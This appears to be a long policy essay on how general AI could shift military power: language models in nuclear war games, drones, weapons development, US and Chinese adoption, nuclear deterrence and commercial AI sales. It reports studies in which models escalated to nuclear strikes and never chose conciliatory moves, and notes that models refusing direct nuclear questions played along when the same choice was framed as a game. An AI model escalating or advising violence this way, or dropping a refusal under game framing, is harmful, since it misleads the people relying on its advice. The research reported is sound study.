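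Bad advice from AI could do the most damage in military planning. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, lists military decision support among the high-risk uses of AI. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, logs that investigators can inspect and tests of how people work with the system. One concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Officers are more prone to this when they have minutes rather than days to approve a plan.

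### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the advice problem by letting language models play national leaders in war games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Kenneth Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

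In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games, with 329 turns in total, to see how reputation and learning affect play. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen it knew.

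Every game involved nuclear threats or alerts by at least one side. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use (nuclear strikes on the battlefield) or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. No model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even the most minor. When models de-escalated, they only reduced their level of violence.

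GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and rarely reached the nuclear battlefield level in such games. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that level every time. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. If the deadlines caused the difference, calm behaviour in tests without them would be poor evidence of how a model behaves in an emergency.

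Games with simulated leaders are limited evidence about deployed systems. A model that plays a president in a game does not control any weapons, and the armies that use language models mostly use them to assist people. Payne's games also rewarded the wrong things, because they always had a winner and a model could win with a nuclear strike without having to govern what was left of its country. The models he tested are also a generation or more behind those of December 2026.

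*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives the objection some support. It describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons and wins immediately by using them. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. How they play may therefore reveal little about what they would tell a general who asked them directly.

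But armies also run war games. A planner who asks a model to play the enemy or score a list of options presents nuclear use as a move in much the same way, and the model may not refuse. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. None of these experiments measures the probability that an AI adviser would help start a war, but they give armies good reason to test an adviser with the prompts and deadlines its users will face, and to check whether it ever recommends backing down.

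### Large numbers of autonomous weapons

Cheap drones changed warfare before general AI played much part in it. They account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People fly most of these drones by remote control, so the figure is evidence for the importance of drones more than of AI.

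Specialised software can already keep a drone on course or hold its camera on a target after the radio link fails. General AI could let one person supervise hundreds of drones by dividing up the targets, reassigning drones as others are lost and explaining the situation in ordinary language. It could also speed up the contest between drone makers and the people who jam their signals. If engineers need two weeks to write software that defeats a new jammer, and an AI system needs a day, the drones are useless for much less of the war.

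Factory output limits how much AI can add to armed force. The number of hits is the number of drones launched multiplied by the share that reach their targets. If an army launches 10,000 drones a month and 20% hit, it gets 2,000 hits. Software that doubles the share gives it 4,000, as many as doubling production would. But even software that made every drone hit would give this army only 10,000 hits a month. To get more, it would need more motors, batteries and explosives. An opponent whose weaker software still hit only 20% of the time could match those 10,000 hits by producing five times as many drones.

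A large drone fleet still needs organisation. The armed force has to store the drones, charge them, move them to the front and train the crews, and commanders have to decide which targets a machine may attack without human approval. The processors on a cheap drone cannot run the largest models, so either a smaller model runs on the drone or a larger one directs it over a radio link that the enemy can jam.

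An army that already has many drones could get some improvement within weeks through a software update. An army with few drones will probably have to wait years, because although general AI could help it design and run the factories, machine tools and parts take time to arrive.

### Faster invention of weapons

General AI could also help invent new weapons. Existing specialised programs simulate the airflow over a wing or predict how a material behaves. A general system could read the literature, choose which simulations to run, interpret the results and propose the next design. Thousands of copies could work on alternatives. Mitre advises the US government to look for paths to a wonder weapon by letting military users experiment with the technology.

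There is much less direct evidence for this mechanism than for cyber operations, and past weapons programmes are a reason for caution. The Manhattan Project employed some of the world's best physicists, but their laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the project's cost. Most of the money went on the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, but the first American squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Much of that time went on building, testing and fixing the aircraft.

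Speeding up design alone can shorten a weapons programme by no more than the time design takes. If design takes a share d of the programme and AI makes it s times faster, the new duration is d/s + (1 − d) of the old one. If design is 30% of a ten-year programme, making it ten times faster cuts the total to 7.3 years, and even instant design would leave seven. To shorten the programme further, AI has to speed up testing and production as well. Simulation can replace some tests, but only where engineers understand the physics well enough to trust the result. Crews also need training, and an army has to work out what the weapon is good for.

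The formula largely doesn't apply to software weapons, because the inventor can test them on a copy of the target program within minutes and reproduce them for free. Results from Irregular suggest that this kind of invention is already speeding up. Small changes to existing drones would be the next fastest, taking perhaps weeks or months. New aircraft, submarines and missile defences will probably still take years, unless general AI also transforms manufacturing.

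### What the United States and China have adopted

In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy based on the view that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. He ordered the Department of Defense's AI office to measure how quickly major projects deploy AI and to report at least monthly. A "barrier removal SWAT team" can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Hegseth also wants more computing power for the military, including data centres on its own land.

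The Pentagon's budget for autonomy and AI is mostly for hardware. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the fiscal 2026 request included the first dedicated line for autonomy and AI systems, at $13.4 billion. The line covered drones, ground vehicles, ships, underwater systems and their software. Only $200 million of it, about 1.5%, was specifically for AI and automation.

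On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build up drones and robotic systems across the armed forces. Congress must still approve it, and the target date is 1 October 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Until then, Project Agincourt is to pair troops with entrepreneurs and adapt weapons quickly. The individual services already have their own programmes, including semi-autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters.

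In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes did not change, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. They include the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and GenAI.mil, a site that has given staff access to generative AI since December 2025. The War Data Platform may turn out to be as important. In July the Pentagon awarded an $821 million order for work to connect its data and tools, which is the kind of problem Estes describes.

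China's programmes are harder to assess because most public accounts rely on American officials and analysts. The March threat assessment called China the United States' most capable competitor in AI and said that it aims to lead the world by 2030. The Cipher Brief reports that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly, adding drone swarms to its military doctrine and involving civilian AI companies in modernising its armed forces. One documented use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology is in military health care. Carlos Perez, a security analyst, points out that China also has unpublished models, so the gap with American models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

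Legal power over a company helps a government obtain a model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons shows the difficulty a government can have with less of that power. But legal power doesn't supply clean data or trained officers, which Chinese commanders need as much as American ones do. The Cipher Brief therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first.

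### Whether adoption matters more than the best model

Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to invent it. The Royal Navy pioneered aircraft carriers, for example, but by 1942 the Japanese and American navies were using them to greater effect. Estes similarly argues that once AI models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has better data, and that a three-month lead can quickly disappear.

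A country with weaker laboratories can still field more advanced AI than its rival if its military adopts new models fast enough to make up the gap. An army's AI trails the best model by roughly its country's lag in development plus the time the army takes to put a model into service. Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by six months, but the US military needs 36 months to adopt a model and the Chinese military needs 24. American troops would then be using AI 36 months behind the best, and Chinese troops AI 30 months behind.

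If both countries' cyber units needed only one month to adopt a new model, the Americans would be one month behind the best model and the Chinese seven. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded in every completed run, so for some targets a single model generation can determine whether an attack works. The claim therefore holds for logistics, drones and most planning, where adoption takes years and differs widely between armies. It is much weaker for cyber operations, which are also the most likely source of a wonder weapon.

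Adopting AI also has to involve more than installing it. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the barriers he wants to remove, while FAS warns that systems may prove brittle once they are in use. An army needs testing to find out whether an AI adviser escalates under a deadline or a drone attacks the wrong lorries. Some tests surely waste time, though, and an army that waits for certainty may go to war with old equipment. The monthly reports Hegseth ordered are meant to measure how fast AI is deployed, so an office could do well on them with a system its officers have good reason not to trust.

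## Whether a lead in AI can become military dominance

A country can develop the best AI while its soldiers still use older systems than the enemy's. Some writers nevertheless expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to dominate all the others, because they think its lead would grow too fast for slow adoption to matter. Their hardest claim to defend is that new weapons could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

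### Three kinds of superiority

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages that would let it dominate the world. The answer depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. The United States and Russia can destroy each other's cities, but this doesn't let either country control the other.

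*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with subnuclear dominance can project power widely and subdue its opponents, but nuclear deterrence still works. The paper's examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly has also upset the nuclear balance, for instance by finding every missile submarine, which leaves its rivals at its mercy.

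Suppose a state could switch off any country's electricity grid. It could put enormous pressure on Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons. Doing the same to Russia would be far more dangerous, because Russian leaders might use nuclear weapons if they thought their state was about to collapse. The attacker would have subnuclear dominance, which would be enough to coerce most countries unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

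A strategic monopoly is similar to a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "strategic monopoly" for the position of a state that has escaped nuclear retaliation. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of anyone, including a company or an AI system, with enough power to rule everybody else, whatever the source of that power. A state could conceivably escape retaliation and still lack the soldiers and officials to govern the countries it had defeated.

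### The argument

The case for dominance has five premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The developer in front pulls away from the others.
3. It turns its AI into usable weapons before rivals catch up.
4. The weapons prevent rivals from retaliating, even with nuclear weapons.
5. The leader uses the weapons or threatens to.

Amadori and colleagues find most of these claims among supporters of the dominance doctrine. A well-known example of the doctrine is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The doctrine also assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI, which many critics doubt.

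Multiplying the chances of each premise gives too low a figure if the premises tend to hold or fail together. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research accelerates explosively, and that each of the other four premises has a 60% chance of holding if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each of the four then has a 28% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 0.28^4, or about 0.6%. The correct chance that all four hold is 0.2 × 0.6^4 + 0.8 × 0.2^4, or about 2.7%. This dependence explains why people who disagree about the speed of AI research also tend to disagree about everything that follows from it.

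### How far a leader can pull away

Thousands of copies of an AI that can do a researcher's work can run at once, and the better AI they produce can do the next round of research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the resulting runaway process an intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If every doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the quality of AI software by 2^r, and AI does research at a speed proportional to that quality, then each doubling of total research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is 1.5, because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and slows if r is 0.7, because each takes about 23% longer.

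Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even instant thinking only doubles the pace. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could design more efficient experiments and better chips. This would help, but new chips would still have to be manufactured. A large acceleration is plausible, but the premise doesn't guarantee a tenfold one.

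If research becomes ten times faster, and the leader reaches that pace six months before its rival, it will make as much progress in those six months as in five years at the old pace (0.5 × 10 = 5). Aschenbrenner writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because the leader could have AI that is far better than people while its rival's is only roughly human-level.

But the rival also speeds up when it reaches the same point. If both then work at ten times the old pace, the leader stays ahead by what used to be five years of progress, but the rival reaches each milestone only six months later. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the doctrine expect any gap to keep growing. The capability gap can grow if progress keeps accelerating, but the delay in months grows only if the rival advances more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, perhaps because it has fewer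 chips. The delay can shrink if the rival steals the leader's models or learns from its published work. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China might deliberately let the United States go first and obtain the results through espionage.

### From a lead to a weapon

The five years of progress exist inside computers. Whether they give the leader a military advantage also depends on how long it takes to build a weapon and how long the rival takes to prepare for it.

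Let L be the number of months before the rival's AI is as good as the leader's is now. The leader needs B months to build and deploy a weapon, and the rival needs C months after catching up to deploy a countermeasure. The weapon is ready after B months and the countermeasure after L + C, so the leader has a window of L + C − B months when the rival has no countermeasure. If the result is zero or negative, the leader has no window.

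Suppose the leader has a six-month lead in AI and starts building a weapon that takes 24 months. The rival's AI will match the leader's starting level after six months, which leaves 18 months before the weapon is ready. If the rival can deploy a countermeasure in that time, the leader gets no period of dominance. The leader's AI will keep improving, but it can't improve the weapon's hardware without adding to the building time.

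| Invented case | Lead (L) | Time to build (B) | Time to counter (C) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weapons programme | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | None |
| Countermeasure as slow as the weapon | 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Much longer lead | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Much faster factories | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
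| Software weapon | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |

A window can therefore open if the lead lengthens, if building becomes faster or if the countermeasure is slow. Forethought describes an "industrial explosion" that would speed up building, in which AI and robots build factories that produce more robots, which build more factories. Aschenbrenner similarly imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", but also claims that months could be decisive. Both can be true only if the leader keeps its lead while it builds or can do something useful with software alone.

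James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that brilliant designs will quickly become weapons. He points to delays in production and training, and to the thousands of decisions that people must agree on even though they want different things and don't share everything they know. Better AI won't remove those conflicts, though it could shorten some of the work. Mueller assumes that large economies and armies will need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives.

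A rival may be able to respond without waiting for better AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, point out that many countermeasures are simple. A rival that sees the leader covering the ocean with sensors can start making decoys at once. Winter-Levy is more worried about AI that improves the analysis of intelligence a state already collects, since rivals might not notice it. Hidden software improvements are therefore more likely than huge construction projects to give the leader a temporary military advantage, and the leader could start using them much sooner.

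### Nuclear retaliation

A temporary lead in AI is of limited use against a nuclear-armed rival that can still retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to launch them or intercept them in flight. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost has been the main obstacle to all three, and that AI could remove it. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture.

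Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on finance, legal and other overheads, and the remaining 31% to 51% on production. If AI eliminated all the research and overhead costs, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks that production also includes some office work, and that military suppliers have more paperwork to cut. This makes large savings believable, but a factor of ten looks optimistic without much better robots.

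Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks cost is not the only obstacle. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that finding all of a rival's weapons may be computationally intractable, meaning that the number of possibilities grows so quickly that no computer could work through them in time. The searcher has to combine incomplete and deliberately misleading data from many sensors, and the hider can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. A good approximation might be enough for an attacker, so proving that the exact problem is intractable would not rule out a successful attack. But the attacker would have trouble knowing whether its approximation was good enough.

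#### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound bends and scatters in it. The newest submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew hears the other.

AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers would look for submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines detected. Each part of the plan has some basis in existing technology, but the drones have limited endurance and must communicate without being detected.

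A country can protect its submarines by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming the sensors or keeping the submarines close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where foreign forces could not follow. The US Navy did have a temporary advantage during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But Winter-Levy says it was never good enough for a disarming strike. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so finding nearly all of a country's submarines would not be enough.

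#### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries. AI is better suited to finding these, because satellites already collect more pictures than analysts can examine, and both countries display the launchers in parades, so their appearance is known.

The area an attacker must search grows quickly with the time since it last saw the launcher. A launcher that travels at v kilometres an hour and was last seen t hours ago could be anywhere in an area of up to π(vt)² square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, a half-hour delay gives about 2,800 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroys launchers within five kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 36 warheads to cover the whole area, ignoring roads and gaps between the blasts. If AI cuts the delay to ten minutes, the attacker needs four.

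By the same formula, if the launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker needs 16 warheads instead of four. Decoys and tunnels help, as they do for air-defence launchers, and the owner can also put netting over roads or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Mobile missiles still look more vulnerable than submarines, especially to an attacker who develops a better search method in secret. This vulnerability matters more to Russia and China than to the United States, Britain or France, which have no such launchers.

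AI can help with deception as well as with searching. Hendrycks and his co-authors list a "fog of war machine" among the superweapons that could weaken deterrence. It would hide a state's forces and intentions behind elaborate deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Geist thinks such machines could instead preserve deterrence by preventing a reliable first strike. His view is more convincing when the task is finding missiles, because the hider needs only a few deceptions to work. But the same machines could make a crisis more dangerous by misleading leaders about an attack.

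#### Missile defence

A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a long-range missile, work out where it is going and hit it. According to Lalwani, American defences would probably stop a single missile but do far worse against a large attack. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio to explain how this could change. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender gains a large advantage. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit.

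Decoys could cancel much of that advantage. Suppose each missile carries its warhead and ten convincing decoys at $10,000 each, bringing the missile's total cost to $1.1 million. A defender who can't tell the warhead from the decoys needs 11 interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million. The defender's AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but rivals can hide how they behave or stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data it learns from. Rivals can also avoid the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a warhead over very long distances, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities.

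A lasting economic lead probably matters most in missile defence, since the leader could keep building interceptors for years. Missile defence is a poor way to exploit a six-month lead, because rivals would see the rocket launches.

#### Command systems

The leader could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the crews. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a large nuclear weapon to destroy. AI would help little in destroying such bunkers, but it could help an attacker break into computers. Models have improved so fast at breaking into simulated company networks that computer intrusion is the most plausible way to use a short lead. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess.

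Nuclear command networks are much better protected than ordinary company networks. States can disconnect the most important parts from other networks, use several kinds of software and give crews codes on paper. An attacker usually needs access well in advance, and the victim may discover the intrusion and suspect that an attack is coming. The attacker also can't test its software on the real network. Fearon adds that any loss of communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

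Even a completely successful first strike might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make a first strike less attractive, but they also increase the danger from a false alarm.

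#### Whether almost all is enough

The attacker has to destroy or disable the submarines, mobile missiles, silos and command systems within the same few minutes, and it can't rehearse the whole operation. Pimpale replies that missile defence could intercept whatever survives. If a rival has 1,000 warheads, a first strike destroys 98% of them and a shield stops 90% of the rest, two get through. But warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together, so if a single submarine carrying 200 escapes, 20 get through the same shield.

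Experts disagree about how much that difference matters. Many academic specialists think that any leader would find the loss of two cities intolerable, and that a 98% successful strike is therefore no more usable than a 90% successful one. American governments have long planned for "damage limitation". They reason that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and that an enemy who knows this will take American threats more seriously. Better AI could strengthen such threats even if a perfect strike remained impossible.

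A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. It also argues that if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger, whoever wins, because states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. The commentary leaves out what the leader could gain without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from a country that has them. He mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. So the leader could become much more dangerous to its neighbours even if it couldn't dominate the world.

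A secure second-strike capability is likely to survive if AI improves over several years and governments respond sensibly. A sudden breakthrough that the leader keeps secret would be more dangerous, particularly for a small or badly run arsenal. Like Pavel and colleagues, Mueller warns that mistaken beliefs could cause conflict, since a rival might consider preventive sabotage even if the capability it fears is impossible.

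### Using superiority

Supporters of the argument don't necessarily expect the leader to attack. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly winning, then offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on who may build superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar for a coalition of democracies. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that strongly criticises the plan, quotes him as calling military superiority "the stick" and a share in the benefits of AI "the carrot".

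Such a deal works only if the weaker side trusts it. If the leader can disarm China whenever it likes, China has little reason to believe a promise of non-interference. Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but a state that accepts this no longer has complete superiority. The deal would probably work better with countries that already trust the leader.

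If the rival can still retaliate, the leader's threats are weaker than its military strength suggests. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy by American standards, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

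A leader might hesitate even if advisers promised a perfect strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to risk American cities on a finding that nobody could test. Pimpale thinks greater accuracy would weaken one moral objection, because attackers could use smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could make an attack more tempting, but it wouldn't reassure a president who doubted the strike would work.

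### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Some people wanted it to use this advantage while it lasted. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recall, but President Truman did not order any.

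One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but it spent most of that time building enough bombs to make a military difference. It had about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and around 40 men needed two days to assemble each one. In 1948 it had about 50 bombs and roughly 30 bombers that could carry them. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

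Stopping the Soviet nuclear programme would have been difficult in any case, because American officials knew little about where its main sites were. They also thought they had more time. In 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, partly because it underestimated how much Soviet scientists had achieved and how much spies such as Klaus Fuchs had helped them.

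Politics also held the United States back. The country had sent most of its soldiers home, and Winter-Levy says its leaders doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to look like aggressors. They instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have left the Americans with a monopoly in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's deal could run into the same problem.

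Threats also achieved little. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though he had no nuclear weapons. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift kept the city supplied. However, Stalin avoided attacking the supply planes, perhaps because he feared a nuclear war, so the American nuclear monopoly may have limited what he was willing to do.

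This history is good evidence that a technological lead doesn't automatically give a country control over its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a country leading in AI would show restraint, since Truman never had a reliable way to disarm the Soviet Union. A country with much better AI might know where its rival's laboratories were and might produce weapons faster. Nuclear bombs also didn't help their owners invent better bombs, whereas AI might help its owner develop better AI and so lengthen its lead.

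Another difference makes an attack less likely today. China and Russia have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons to fire back, while the Soviet Union had none in 1948. But the American nuclear monopoly is a single case, involving an elected government that had just finished a world war. A dictator who expected to lose power might choose differently. So might a government that could use a cyberattack to cripple a rival's AI programme without killing anyone, an option Truman did not have.

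## Commercial use: how selling general AI moves power

A country with the best AI may gain more power by selling it than by building weapons with it. Sales pay for better models and make buyers depend on the seller. They also let rivals buy the technology, study it and imitate it. How much power moves, and to whom, depends largely on the terms on which developers sell or release their models.

### Three sets of terms

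Most customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers and never have a copy of it. Others run a licensed copy on their own computers under a contract with the developer. If a model has open weights, anybody can download and run it.

| Terms | Who can cut off the user | Who can misuse what |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer, the owner of the data centre, or a government that can give either of them orders | Users can misuse whatever the safeguards let through. The developer can misuse the users' data or secretly alter the model |
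| Licensed copy | Nobody can easily stop the copy, but the developer can withhold updates and repairs | The licensee can misuse the whole model out of the developer's sight, and so can anyone who steals it |
| Open weights | Nobody, although a government can restrict sales of the chips that run the model | Anyone with enough computing power can remove the safeguards and misuse the whole model |

Suppose a national tax office uses a model to look for fraud in tax returns. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the office could lose access to it. The developer may also be able to read the returns, and could in principle alter the model so that it overlooks certain taxpayers. But the arrangement has a safety benefit. If a corrupt official asks for help blackmailing taxpayers, the model may refuse, and the developer can close the account.

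With a licensed copy, the office could carry on for years after a quarrel with the developer, although its model would become outdated. The developer would probably never learn about the blackmail. Each additional copy also makes theft more likely. If 50 customers hold copies, and each has an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the thief publishes the model, the developer can no longer keep it from anybody through its contracts with the other 49 customers.

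Open weights give the tax office the most independence, but they give criminals the same independence. A developer can try releasing only part of a system. In CFG's Plateau scenario, an American company publishes a model's weights but withholds the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Volunteers quickly write their own version of that software. Researchers also remove the model's built-in safeguards, though this takes longer.

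Customers have some power over developers too, since they can stop paying. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, though none provided more than a tenth. Customers that large can bargain over terms, but a smaller one, such as a tax office, probably can't.

### Revenue and adoption in 2026

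Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November, and they give an unusually clear view of the market. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The first half brought in $16.3 billion, so the third quarter brought in about $16.9 billion. American rules require the annual accounts in a share prospectus to be audited, but interim figures like those for 2026 normally are not.

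Figures for OpenAI are much less certain. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (roughly a year's sales at the current rate) near $70 billion. That figure is also unaudited.

Anthropic's net loss makes it look far less profitable than it is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, most of it from revaluing financing agreements as the company's own value rose. The loss from running the business was $693 million, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes a small operating profit in the second quarter. The share sale then raised $81.3 billion, which is roughly what Britain spends on its armed forces in a year and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), a record.

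Large companies are buying quickly. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Smaller firms are further behind. The share of all American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

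These sums are still small compared with the value of the work AI might do. Anthropic estimates that the world's knowledge workers, the people who work mainly with information, produced $40 trillion of value in 2025. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic's annual revenue would be less than 0.2% of that. But revenue only counts what customers pay, and the value they get may be much greater.

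### Growth, taxes and military budgets

Faster growth gives a government a larger economy to tax, and so more to spend on its armed forces. The effect takes time to build. The examples below start with two equal economies and use invented growth rates.

| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Leader's size relative to the follower after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 1.10 |
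| 10% | 3% | 1.93 |
| 20% | 3% for two years, then 20% | 1.36 |
| 20% | 3% | 4.61 |

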